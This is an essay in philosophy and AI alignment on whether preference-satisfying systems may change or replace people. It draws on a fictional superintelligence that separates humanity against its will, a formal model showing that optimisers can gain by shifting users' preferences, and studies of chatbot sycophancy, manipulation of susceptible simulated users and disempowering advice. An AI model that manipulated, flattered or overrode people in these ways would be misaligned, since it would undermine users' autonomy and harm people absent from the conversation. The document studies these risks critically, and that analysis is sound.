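# Whether optimising systems may alter or replace people to suit preferences, and what respect for persons requires

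## What would it mean for a system to alter or replace people?

An optimiser is a system that picks whatever actions score highest on a given measure. If the measure is how satisfied people are, the system can raise the score by changing the world, for example by curing a disease, shortening a commute or finding someone a better job. It can also raise the score by making people stop wanting what they lack, or by replacing people who are hard to please with people who are easier to please. Philosophers have long argued about what people owe one another simply as persons, when a desire is truly one's own, and whether anyone can replace a person someone loves. Those arguments bear on what such a system may do, since its measure alone would favour remaking people whenever that raised the score most.

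### A failed utopia

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the risks of artificial intelligence, described an extreme case in his 2009 short story "Failed Utopia #4-2". A man called Stephen Grass wakes in a windowless stone cell. His body is younger, a fingertip he lost long ago to a knife has come back, and his wedding ring is gone. A woman sits weeping in the corner, more beautiful than anyone he has met, including his wife, and insists that she had nothing to do with it. He tells her not to get ideas because he is happily married, and she replies that he no longer is.

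Then a withered figure appears and explains itself in a fable. A man who was almost wise found a lamp with an infant genie in it and decided to raise the genie himself. He wished for people to be happy, because he thought this wish contained all the others, and he taught the genie what the old tales teach about happiness, such as that hard work lifts people up and that love outlasts possessions. He also gave it 107 precautions. He made it never want to lie, to arrange people's lives from outside or, above all, to tamper with anyone's mind or personality. Then one day, over about three hours, the genie grew up. The woman says plainly that somebody programmed a self-improving AI badly and that it is now extremely powerful.

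The AI has permanently reversed Stephen's ageing, placed guards in the air that prevent lethal violence, made his body able to heal from anything less, and prepared a mild country where food is easy to gather. It regrets that its last measure will upset him for a while. It says men and women can make each other somewhat happy but not most happy, even when they truly love each other, because each sex is too different from what the other wants in a partner. Changing that would mean altering their minds, which the AI does not want to do. So it has moved all the men to one planet and all the women to another, and has created ideal partners for both. The woman in the cell is one of these partners. She is conscious, calls herself a person and is five minutes old, so the plan has also created a new population with moral claims of its own. The AI expects humanity to be considerably happier from about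 a week on.

Stephen objects, but the AI can already predict every argument he will make. It knows what program people would have chosen for it had they foreseen the result, but it is not programmed to care. Its maker left objections like his off the list of prohibitions, understanding that people can be mistaken about what will make them happy. His wife Helen and his daughter Lisa are well and will have long, happy lives, but he will not see them for a long time. He will need decades to develop a way of reaching Helen, and she will not stay faithful that long. Stephen tells the AI that its death would make him very happy. It answers that 89.8% of the human species has asked for the same thing. One of the 107 precautions ends its existence at 90%, and moments later it vanishes, but the changes it made remain. Stephen walks out onto the new grass of Mars, finds Earth in the sky, a blue point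 of light, says his wife's name and vomits.

The precautions mostly hold, as far as a reader can tell. The AI doesn't lie or edit anyone's mind, and it disappears when it is supposed to. The 90% rule makes people's wishes decisive, but only after the AI has acted, and it removes the only agent that could have reversed the changes.

The story is a thin picture of human life, since it leaves out gay couples and the sisters, friends and colleagues who are now on the other planet. Even so, many of its first readers thought its world was clearly better than the real one. Yudkowsky, who had argued against made-to-order partners in a companion essay, replied that he would probably choose that world over the present too, because people are dying in the present. So if the utopia fails, a lack of happiness is not obviously the reason.

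In an earlier version, Jack Williamson's novelette "With Folded Hands" (1947), the machines do edit minds. Robots directed to serve and obey people and guard them from harm take over every risky activity and operate on the brains of those who resist. Their inventor comes back from surgery with no memory of his former life and says he is happy.

### Four ways to remove a frustration

Yudkowsky's AI pursues happiness even when that means overriding what people want. Another system might aim at what people want instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, in which an agent ranks one thing above another. Stephen ranks life with Helen above life with the woman in the cell, so a system that honoured this ranking would send him home. But a preference is a fact about a person, and a powerful enough system can change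 such facts, or change which people exist.

Suppose two people, A and B, live together. A wants to spend all seven evenings of the week with B, and B wants to spend three with A. Each starts with a score of 10 and loses one point for every evening above or below the number they want. At five evenings, each scores 8. At seven, A scores 10 and B scores 6, and at three the scores are reversed. The average is 8 for any number from three to seven, so no rearrangement of the week can raise it. This is friction, in which frustration arises because the two people do not fit each other's wishes, not because the world is short of anything.

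An optimiser can raise the average to 10 in four ways.

| What the system does | Who then lives with whom | Evenings together | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits A to want three evenings | A with B | 3 | 10 |
| Edits B to want seven evenings | A with B | 7 | 10 |
| Separates them and gives A a substitute for B | A with C, who wants seven; B with D, who wants three | 7 for A, 3 for B | 10 |
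| Replaces A with someone easier to please | B with E, who wants three; A is gone | 3 | 10 |

These options score the same on the measure, and an optimiser with no other guidance would presumably take whichever needs the fewest resources. But they differ enormously for A and B. If the system edits A, A scores the same week at 10 instead of 6. If it separates them, both keep their wishes but lose each other.

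Replacing A is also odd because it raises the average only if A is no longer counted. Suppose A lives on alone, wanting seven evenings of company and getting none. A then scores 3, B and E score 10 each, and the average is about 7.7, which is lower than at the start. To avoid this, the system must either find A a companion too, which turns the plan into a separation, or ensure that A is no longer there to be scored.

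The scores themselves depend on choices made by whoever builds the measure, because a preference alone gives only an order. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, the economist Vilfredo Pareto argued in the early twentieth century that nobody could measure pleasure accurately, and that social scientists should therefore report only how people rank their options. Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, worked out how to represent the strength of a person's preferences in numbers. Those numbers still do not show how a point for one person compares with a point for another, so the builder has to decide that. The builder also has to decide whose preferences to count: those people hold now, those the same people will hold once the system has finished, or those of whoever exists at the end.

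### Harm, will and loss

Stephen's horror in the cell has at least three possible grounds. He may be worse off, the AI has overridden his will, and he has lost Helen, who may be irreplaceable. The story combines these grounds, but any one of them can be present without the others.

The first question is whether anyone is worse off. If the AI's forecast is right, Stephen will be healthy and ageless, and he will live with someone who suits him better than his wife did. If a good life is a happy life, he has gained. If a good life consists in getting what one prefers, the answer depends on when his preferences are assessed, because the Stephen in the cell wants Helen and the Stephen of ten years later may not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, few people hold that satisfying just any preference makes up a person's well-being, though several authors defend more refined versions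 of the idea. So even an accurate high score for satisfaction doesn't settle whether people are doing well.

The AI has clearly overridden Stephen's will. It tells him that it wants him to be happy even against his will, which is plainly paternalism (interfering with people for their own good). The standard objection to paternalism appeals to autonomy, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes as the capacity to be one's own person and to live by reasons and motives that are one's own, rather than the product of manipulation or other distorting forces. The entry distinguishes this from freedom, which is the ability to act on one's desires, whether or not those desires are independent and authentic. In the cell, Stephen has lost much of his freedom because he cannot get to Helen, but his wish to reach her is entirely his own.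 After some years on Mars, he might be free to do exactly as he pleases but no longer have desires that are his own, because the AI designed the place knowing that what pleased him would change.

A system can override someone without making them worse off by any measure. If it edits A overnight without asking, A wakes up content with three evenings and B is delighted. A system can also harm someone without overriding them. A might request the edit and then find life with a cooler attachment to B rather flat.

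The loss of Helen raises a different question, which is whether people are fungible. A thing is fungible if something else of equal value can replace it without loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on love gives the example of money, since two people can exchange two five-dollar bills for a ten and neither is poorer. The entry raises the worry that people might be fungible to those who love them. If Stephen loves Helen for her good qualities, then another woman with the same qualities ought to do just as well, and one who has more of them gives him a reason to "trade up". The AI has traded up on his behalf, and he reacts as if he had been robbed. The loss of his daughter, Lisa, is a clearer case. The AI offers him nobody in her place, and it is hard to see how offering a more satisfactory daughter would have been any better.

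Consent does not remove this worry. Suppose A dies of an illness nobody could have cured, the system then offers B the easier companion, E, and B gladly accepts. The system has overridden no one, and B's score has risen from 8 to 10. But A is still dead, and the score cannot measure whether E makes up for that loss.

Respect for persons bears on both the overriding and the loss. It is the regard that people owe to anyone simply as a person, unlike esteem, which people have to earn. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Respect* (2003) credits the eighteenth-century philosopher Immanuel Kant with being the first major Western thinker to put it at the centre of moral theory. The entry lists several elements of respect, including attention, which means taking someone seriously, and deference, which means yielding to the claims they make. Yudkowsky's AI attends to Stephen more closely than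 any human could, since it knows him well enough to predict all his arguments, but it yields to none of them. The entry also says that regarding a person as merely useful is commonly thought a central form of disrespect. That charge fits the AI less well, because it wants nothing from Stephen except that he be happy. The suspicion is more that he matters to it as a place where happiness can occur, and that it could replace him with any other such place.

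Forbidding the system to edit minds, an obvious safeguard, can give it a reason to separate people or get rid of them. For A and B, the rule excludes the first two rows of the table but leaves the last two, which score just as well. An optimiser that might have made A a little less keen on company may now part the couple or get rid of A instead, and many couples would surely have preferred the small adjustment. The maker of the AI in the story imposed this rule and the AI obeyed it, but the AI gave its aversion to touching minds as the reason it separated the sexes. The rule also did not require the AI to ask anyone's permission.

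It is not even clear how well the rule protected minds. The AI tells Stephen that his relationship with his family will have changed by the time he sees them again. It expects his and Helen's attachment to each other to fade after a few decades apart, with the help of two companions made for the purpose, so it need not alter either of their minds directly.

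## Why would a system that satisfies preferences change people, and do current ones?

Real systems can change people indirectly too, on a small scale, because what people see and do affects what they want. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, point out that behaviour often comes before preference. Someone who clicks on a video because it is at the top of the page may end up liking that sort of video. A recommender system (software that selects what a news feed or video site shows next) treats the click as evidence of taste and offers more of the same, so it can produce the preference it was supposed to satisfy.

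Such drift could go in any direction, and the designers need not have intended it. The more serious possibility is that a system scores better when it steers people, so training it harder to satisfy them makes it change them more.

### A person whose evaluations can change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, work out when that happens. They begin with the Markov decision process, a standard mathematical description of an agent that acts step by step. At each step the agent takes an action, the world moves from one state to another, and the agent receives a number called the reward. The agent's task is to collect as much reward as it can over a set number of steps, called the horizon, H.

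The usual version has one reward function throughout, so it assumes that the person whose wishes the agent serves never changes. Carroll and colleagues drop that assumption. Their model, the dynamic reward Markov decision process, has five parts:

- S is the set of possible states of the world, and s is any one of them.
- Θ is the set of conditions the person's mind might be in, and θ is any one of them. It covers whatever affects the person's evaluations, including preferences, beliefs and emotions.
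- A is the set of actions open to the system, and a is any one of them.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that action a, in state s and with the person in condition θ, leads to state s′ and condition θ′.
- R_θ(s, a, s′) is the score that a person in condition θ gives to that step.

T is the important part because one action can change the world (s), the person (θ), or both. For the couple A and B, s changes when they spend one fewer evening together, and θ changes when A comes to want fewer evenings together.

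Once θ can change, "collect as much reward as possible" no longer picks out one goal, since the same step can score badly with the person before the change and well with the person after it. A simple answer is to let people score each step as they are when it happens, and to add up the scores:

U = R_θ₀(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R_θ₁(s₁, a₁, s₂) + … + R_θ_{H−1}(s_{H−1}, a_{H−1}, s_H)

Carroll and colleagues argue that some recommender systems already pursue roughly this goal. Developers train them by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by reward) to maximise total engagement, such as clicks. Each click reflects the user as they are at that moment, including any changes the system has caused. This is one of eight possible goals that the paper compares, all of which have drawbacks.

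To say that a system has changed someone, one needs to know how that person would have turned out without it. Carroll and colleagues use an inaction baseline, which is the course a person's evaluations would have taken had the system done nothing at every step. Write π for the system's policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions, and π_noop for the policy of always doing nothing. The system influences the person if the two policies give different probabilities to the possible courses:

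P(θ₀, …, θ_{H−1} | π) ≠ P(θ₀, …, θ_{H−1} | π_noop)

A goal creates an influence incentive if every policy that is optimal for that goal influences the person. If even one optimal policy left the person on the baseline, the system could get its top score without influencing them.

The definition is deliberately broad. It includes side effects, so a system can have an influence incentive even if nothing in its training targeted the person's mind. It also includes welcome influence, such as that of a good tutor. Applying it requires specifying what counts as doing nothing, which is hard for a system that has to show people something. In one news feed example, Carroll and colleagues treat the articles that readers would vote up as the default, and they concede that the choice is somewhat arbitrary.

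### When pushing pays

In the main example, a system decides whether to show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Showing them turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, or keeps him one, while doing nothing lets him return to his original outlook. Nothing else changes, and the score Bob gives each action depends on his outlook at the time.

| Bob's outlook | System pushes conspiracy content | System does nothing |
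|---|---|---|
| Original | −100 | +10 |
| Altered | +100 | −100 |

If the system has only one step, pushing scores −100 and doing nothing scores 10, so it leaves Bob alone. With two steps, the first push scores −100 and the second scores 100, because by then Bob is a conspiracy theorist and enjoys it. The total is 0, against 20 for doing nothing twice. With three steps, pushing scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, against 30 for doing nothing. Each further step adds 100 to the total for pushing and 10 to the total for doing nothing, so pushing scores higher whenever there are more than two steps.

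The original Bob would score three pushes at −300 and three steps of inaction at 30. The altered Bob would score them at 300 and −300. Each view is consistent, but they rank the two options in opposite order. The system's total takes its first score from the original Bob and the rest from the altered Bob, who exists only because of the first push. Lengthening the horizon just adds more scores from the altered Bob.

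One could object that −100 is too small. If becoming a conspiracy theorist would be a disaster, the original Bob's penalty should cover all the time he would spend as one, and so grow with the horizon. Carroll and colleagues reply that the altered Bob could then inflate his scores in the same way to protect his own outlook, the original Bob would have to inflate his again, and so on without end. A critic might deny the altered Bob that right because the system made him. That seems reasonable, but it is a judgement about which Bob should count, and it can't be derived from the scores.

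The paper's Theorem 1 generalises the example. It concerns a person with just two possible outlooks, in a finite world where each action has a definite result. The system can reach a state in which a particular action changes the person's outlook. Nothing else can cause the change, and nothing can reverse it. The theorem then compares two long-run averages:

- the average score per step that the system could get after the change, as the altered person would score it;
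- the best average score per step that it could get without ever causing the change, as the original person would score it.

If the first average exceeds the second by some margin, then over a long enough horizon every optimal policy changes the person.

The reason is the same as with Bob. The system pays the cost of the change once, while the margin accumulates at every step. If the change costs 1,000 points and the margin is 2 points a step, the change pays for itself after 500 steps. Doubling the person's initial horror would only double the wait. (Strictly, Bob falls outside the theorem because he recovers whenever the system stops pushing, but in his case the arithmetic is easy to check directly.)

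The theorem makes some large assumptions. It assumes that scores can be added up over time, and that a point from the original person is worth the same as a point from the altered one. This raises the old problem of comparing one person's points with another's, here between two stages of one life. The system must also be able to make the change and, in practice, to find out how. Finally, the altered person must be easier to satisfy than the original, so the pressure is to change people in that direction.

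The model follows a single person, so it doesn't cover substitution, but a similar calculation applies to a system that scores whoever is present. Finding new companions for A and B raised the average weekly score from 8 to 10. If grief at parting lowered each one's total by 20 points, the gain of 2 points a week would offset the loss in ten weeks, and an optimiser with a longer horizon than that would separate them.

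A system with one step to go leaves the original Bob alone, but a short horizon doesn't prevent influence that brings an immediate reward. Clickbait, for example, gets more engagement today but leaves readers disillusioned with the site tomorrow, so a system with a one-step horizon would choose it, while one with a longer horizon might not. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

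The scores for doing nothing in Bob's table come from an appendix, where Carroll and colleagues apply the same mathematics to a different story. Diana is tired and on the couch with her phone, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. When tired, she scores being nudged at −100 and being left alone at 10. When energised, she scores them at 100 and −100, and she wants to be nudged even when she is tired and won't want it. Many people would approve of the trainer, but few would approve of what happens to Bob. Yet the two cases have identical states, actions, transitions and scores, so a system given only these cannot treat them differently.

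The paper also gives a more ordinary case. Alice has health problems, so she asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget all that and order fast food. It is already unclear which request the assistant should honour. Now suppose its developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and it learned during training that soothing her worries about her health worked better than constantly encouraging her to eat well. It soothes her, and she eats badly without guilt and ends up truly satisfied, though the Alice who made the first request might be horrified and call the soothing manipulation. This leaves open whether her later satisfaction excuses the change. Her case is in one way more worrying than Bob's, because she may never object at any point.

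An assistant could also influence people by keeping them as they are. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind model a population in which everyone has a personal assistant that learns its user's values and acts on what it has learned. At each step, the assistant's estimate of the user's values, M, moves part of the way towards the user's current values, V. The assistant also shifts the user's values towards M by α(M − V), where α is the strength of its influence. Suppose events have moved someone from 0.2 to 0.6 on some scale of values, but the assistant's estimate has only reached 0.3. If α is 0.5, the assistant pulls the user back by 0.15, to 0.45. In the model, people use an assistant more when it matches their values closely, even if those values no longer match those of the society around them. The researchers conclude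 that strong and unchanging alignment can lock values in. They built the pull into the model, so the simulations show its consequences but are not evidence that real assistants exert it.

### What users reward

Earlier experiments on trained systems used simulated people. Carroll and three co-authors, in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), used users' histories to predict how their preferences would respond to a new recommender, and proposed penalising a recommender that pushed those preferences too far from their natural course. Marcus Williams and colleagues (2024) used feedback from simulated users to train language models, which learned to manipulate susceptible users while behaving properly with the others. These experiments showed that optimisation can find such strategies, but neither changed a real person.

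The pressure on chatbots to change real users comes largely from ratings, since developers commonly train chatbots partly on people's judgements of their replies. Carroll and colleagues liken this to having people score a whole conversation by the preferences they hold at the end of it, which rewards a model for winning them over by any available means, including flattery, sounding authoritative and hiding information.

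Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how much chatbots flatter users and how the flattery affects people who have quarrelled with someone. They first gave 11 models 11,587 prompts. These included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly, all chosen because the forum had decided that the writer did. The models sided with the writer in 51% of these cases. Across all the prompts, they affirmed users' past or planned actions 49% more often than people did. The models included GPT-4o and Llama 3 models, so the exact rates may not hold for the assistants of late 2026.

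In Cheng and colleagues' most realistic experiment, 800 people in the United States each recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it over eight turns with a chatbot set either to endorse their actions or to disapprove of them. On seven-point scales, people who had talked to the endorsing chatbot rated themselves about 1 point more in the right (25%) than those who had talked to the disapproving one, and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair things (10%). Two more experiments, with 1,605 people, used imagined disputes and a single written reply. The gaps were larger, at 1.6 to 2.1 points for being in the right and 1.0 to 1.3 points for repair. In letters that participants wrote to the other party, three quarters of those who had received the disapproving response apologised or admitted fault, compared with half of those who had received the endorsing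 one.

Participants rated the flattering version's replies 9 to 15% higher in quality, trusted it more and were 13% more inclined to come back. Being told that the advice came from a person rather than an AI made little difference to their judgement of the quarrel, though they said they trusted the supposed person more. So training on user ratings would favour the same replies that shifted people's judgement.

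The experiments don't show that flattery leaves people worse disposed than they were before the chat. They compared endorsement with disapproval and had no neutral condition, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval, so some of the gap may come from the disapproving chatbot making people more contrite. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) add in the preprint of the same research that they deliberately asked for ambiguous, low-stakes conflicts, in which people's views had room to change. Participants also stated their intentions straight after one exchange, and nobody checked whether they later made up with the other person, so this is evidence only of a momentary effect.

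*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million real conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic. They looked for exchanges that could lead someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that were not really their own, or act in ways that did not fit their values. They call this disempowerment. Because a transcript seldom reveals what someone values, they mostly rated the potential for disempowerment, from none to severe.

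Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe potential for distorted beliefs, appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software development, which made up some 40% of the traffic. In one cluster of conversations, Claude wrote complete romantic messages for users over 50 to 100 exchanges or more, with emojis and instructions on how many hours to wait before replying, and the users seem to have sent them nearly word for word. In other clusters, it called people in the user's life "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the user what to do about the relationship. Claude had heard only the user's side in those cases, and its advice could harm the absent partner or friend.

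Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs of actual harm. They found people acting on false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, about 1 in 2,000, and taking actions they later regretted or disowned in 0.018%, about 1 in 5,500. Some users who had sent messages drafted by Claude came back to say that it hadn't been them talking. The researchers found no case in which a user had demonstrably adopted a value judgement at odds with their own values. This result deserves attention because that category is the closest to editing a person, but such a change would be hard to detect in a single transcript, since a person whose values had shifted would probably see nothing to complain about.

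The ratings are consistent with the flattery experiments. Among conversations with user feedback, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a thumbs-up more often than average. Such conversations also became more common in the feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, and a change in who was leaving feedback could explain it. Another AI model, Claude Opus 4.5, classified the conversations. Its labels were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but this is a fairly generous test because the scale has only four levels.

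Something close to Bob's case has also been tested on real people. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 3,996 Americans talked with a chatbot about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to argue either for or against the theory, and it could raise belief substantially as well as lower it. People it had argued towards a theory rated it as more informative and collaborative than people it had argued away from one, and they came away with more trust in AI. Their approval resembles that of the altered Bob. But here the persuasion came from the researchers' instructions rather than from an attempt to please anyone. A later correction also undid the effect, an instruction to use only accurate information greatly weakened it, and one model,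 GPT-5.2, almost entirely refused to promote the theories.

### How long the changes last

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) found that short dialogues with an AI chatbot reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and Tomašev and colleagues report that the effect lasted at least two months. This is good evidence that AI can change people durably, though the change was more in belief than in desire, and in a direction most people would welcome.

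*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports another experiment, in which a chatbot tried to strengthen or weaken people's own views on subjects such as housing and immigration, or talked with them about something other than politics. The attempts to weaken people's views lowered their confidence in them for up to 21 days, while the attempts to strengthen them had no detectable effect. This seems to conflict with the idea that agreeable chatbots make people ever surer of themselves. However, the flattery experiments dealt with subjects such as quarrels with friends, and they compared encouragement with disapproval rather than with a neutral chat. The lack of a detectable effect when the comparison was neutral gives some support to the suspicion that disapproval produced part of the gap in the flattery experiments.

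The most direct test of slow, hidden influence found very little. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, divided 3,160 people into three groups. For eight weeks, a chatbot covertly argued against each user's view of universal basic income (a regular payment from the state to everyone) whenever the subject came up in the first group. The second group had a single, openly persuasive conversation, and the third had neither. The covert campaign moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (95% confidence interval from just below zero to 0.069), so the true effect could be nil. The single open conversation moved them by about 0.36, roughly ten times as much. The researchers found no clear sign that the covert effect grew over the eight weeks, as it would be expected to if small pushes added up.

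*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) similarly finds no evidence of AI persuasion in the world at large comparable to that seen in experiments, although any campaign or intelligence agency could attempt it. In experiments, frontier models now out-argue champion debaters and professional canvassers, by about 5 points of opinion across nearly 20,000 conversations in one study from the UK AI Security Institute.

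These results count against the view that chatbots covertly change people's political views, but they count less against the mechanism that Carroll and colleagues describe. Their theorem applies only where the system has some action that really changes the person, and covert argument about basic income seems to change people very little. The chatbot in this experiment was also following an instruction to contradict people. A system trained on user satisfaction would have no reason to keep using a method that barely worked, and it would more likely agree with its users than argue against them.

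An artificial companion can substitute for people by taking time and affection that would otherwise go to them. *Living with AI Companions (2026)* reports that sustained AI companionship predicts lower well-being through reduced interaction with other people. Some of this link may instead arise because people who are already withdrawing from others turn to a companion.

Random assignment deals with this problem, and the one available trial of companions found no general harm. Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano (2025) had 183 people either chat with an AI companion or play word games every day for 21 days. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets (2026)* reports that the companion had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or human relationships. Within the companion group, people who wanted more social connection tended to treat the chatbot as more human, and people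 who treated it as more human reported larger effects on their dealings with others. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. But three weeks of assigned chat is not much like a year-long relationship that someone has sought out.

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction (2026)* reports a larger trial, which asked 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either one day or fourteen. Most of them were not looking for company, and 84.4% said productivity was their most frequent use. Fourteen days without AI still left people slightly less lonely than one day did (a coefficient of −0.10, p = 0.03). Two weeks after they went back to using AI, the difference remained and was, if anything, larger (−0.16, p = 0.02).

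The estimates are small and not very precise, and participants knew whether they had given up AI for a day or a fortnight. But the benefit lasted after they started using it again. If an assistant simply took up hours that people would otherwise spend together, the benefit should have faded. Perhaps some of them got back into the habit of asking a colleague or a friend during the break, and kept it up.

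## If people are satisfied afterwards, has anything gone wrong?

Suppose a system makes a lasting change to what someone wants, and the person is satisfied afterwards. Whether the change harmed them depends on what makes a life go well. Derek Parfit sorts the answers into three groups in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Hedonists hold that the best life for someone is the happiest one. Desire-fulfilment theorists hold that it is the one that best fulfils their desires. Objective list theorists hold that certain things, such as knowledge or being a good parent, are good for people whether or not they want them.

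One case can test all of these. Ruth has 100 desires about her own life, all equally strong, and her life fulfils 60 of them. She has work she likes, a good marriage and a garden. The other 40 include wishes to play the cello well, though no teacher lives nearby, and to be close again to a brother who has stopped answering her letters. One night a system leaves the 60 alone and replaces the 40 with desires that her life already fulfils, so Ruth wakes up with all 100 fulfilled. When she later learns what happened, she says sincerely that she is glad.

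### How it feels from the inside

A hedonist would judge the edit by how Ruth's days feel. It helped her if the unanswered letters had made her miserable, but if the cello was an idle wish that never troubled her, losing that wish made no difference.

Parfit prefers a version of hedonism on which one state of mind is better for someone than another if she prefers it, knowing what both are like. Near the end of his life Freud refused painkillers because he would rather think in torment than be confusedly euphoric, and on this view his life went better for it. On the same view, changing people's attitudes can also benefit them. After taking certain drugs, people report that a sensation is the same as before but that they no longer mind it. Parfit would count such a drug as an effective painkiller. So changing a desire isn't always a way of dodging the problem, because the problem with pain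 may be that we dislike it.

But a hedonist has no objection in principle to a simpler plan, which is to leave Ruth's desires alone and forge letters from her brother. If she never finds out, her days feel just as good as if he had written.

Robert Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, considered an extreme case, a machine that gives people any experiences they choose by stimulating their brains. They would float in a tank without knowing it, believing they were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick thinks we would refuse to spend our lives this way, and concludes that something besides experience must matter to us. He suggests that people want to actually do things and not just seem to do them, to be a certain sort of person, and to have contact with a reality that isn't man-made.

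Nozick then imagines other machines that supply what the experience machine lacks. A transformation machine would turn people into whoever they would like to be, so long as they remained themselves. Nozick thinks nobody would use it to become brave and witty and then climb into the tank, so good experiences and good qualities together are still not enough. A result machine would produce in the world any result its user would have produced. This adds the missing effect on reality, but the machine is still unappealing. Nozick is most disturbed that these machines live people's lives for them.

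Most of this doesn't apply to Ruth's case. Her garden is real, nobody is deceiving her, and she still does things for herself. The transformation machine is the closest parallel, but it makes people into what they would like to be, whereas the system made Ruth into someone her circumstances could satisfy. Nozick's argument is also about people who then enter the tank, and he doesn't claim that using the transformation machine alone would be a mistake.

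If contact with reality matters only because people want it, a system could remove that want and then put Ruth in the tank without making her worse off. Nozick saw this danger, and wrote in 1989 that connection to reality is important whether or not people desire it, and that this is why they desire it. This puts connection to reality on an objective list of goods, which a committed desire theorist will not accept. Fred Feldman, in *What we learn from the experience machine* (2011), suggests that Nozick's experience machine passage may work as a Rorschach test, since different readers find different arguments in it.

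### Adding up desires

Desire theorists can reject the forged letters more easily, because Ruth wants her brother to write, not merely to believe that he has. One such view, which Parfit calls the Success Theory, counts all of a person's desires about her own life, and treats each as fulfilled only if things really are as she wants. The simplest version adds points for fulfilled desires and subtracts points for unfulfilled ones, with more points for stronger desires. If each desire is worth one point, Ruth's 60 fulfilled desires and 40 unfulfilled ones give her a starting total of 60 − 40 = 20.

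| What the system does | Fulfilled | Unfulfilled | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| Deletes the 40 unfulfilled desires | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Replaces them with 40 that her life already fulfils | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Leaves them alone and adds 200 that her life already fulfils | 260 | 40 | 220 |

The system scores highest by ignoring Ruth's disappointments and giving her many new wishes that are already fulfilled, such as having ten fingers or living at her own address. Counting the proportion of desires fulfilled instead would give the last row only 87%. But under that measure, deleting an unfulfilled desire also raises the score, and someone whose only wish is granted scores perfectly.

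Parfit objects to adding up desires with the example of an addictive drug. Someone offers to inject you with it, and from then on you will wake each morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire is neither pleasant nor painful, but it becomes very painful if you don't satisfy it within an hour. You will always have ample supplies, and you will barely feel the injections. You would rather not become an addict, and afterwards you would always mildly regret it, because the only real nuisance is carrying the drug around.

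If each morning's desire has a strength of 10 and the regret has a strength of 2, addiction adds 8 points a day, or about 2,900 a year. The adding view therefore implies that the injection is a great favour. Parfit finds this implausible, as most readers probably will. He considers ignoring any desire that a person would prefer not to have, but this would wrongly imply that great pain isn't bad for people. People in great pain want it to stop, and they would prefer not to have that desire.

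Parfit concludes that it is more plausible to count only global preferences, which are preferences about one's life, or some part of it, considered as a whole. The addict's global preference is not to be an addict. That preference already takes the morning cravings into account, so they needn't be counted again. He reaches the same verdict about a choice between fifty superb years and an endless life that is barely worth living. The small daily satisfactions of the endless life would eventually add up to more than the fifty years, but he doesn't believe they would make it a better life.

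This deals with the drug because the addict's view of addiction never changes, but Ruth's view of her life does. Before the edit, she would presumably have preferred to go on loving the cello and missing her brother, and now she prefers the life she has. Parfit discusses a milder conflict of this kind. He could spend an evening at a party or at home with *King Lear*, and he would be glad of his choice either way. He proposes comparing how glad he would be. If he would be only mildly glad to have gone to the party but very glad to have stayed in, staying in gave him the better evening. This test is sensible for choosing an evening but not for judging Ruth's edit, because a system that can edit her preferences can also control how glad she will be.

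*Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* adapts a case from the philosopher Richard Arneson, who imagines a pill that would make him abandon his spouse, his friends, philosophy and mountain biking. In the essay's version, he would then live alone, happily and obsessively reading science. He is already doing very well, nobody deceives him, and by stipulation the pill leaves him better off overall, even after counting the frustration of his old desires. If well-being is all that matters, he should take it. The political philosopher John Rawls used the term "bare persons" for people who would give up any conviction or loyalty for greater satisfaction.

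The essay defends a preference-affecting view, on which there is reason to satisfy the preferences people have but no reason to create new ones in order to satisfy them. On this view, Ruth gains nothing from her 40 new desires. Whether she has lost anything depends on whether her old desires would have been satisfied. If her brother would have written next spring, the edit is a real loss to her, because she won't care much when his letter arrives.

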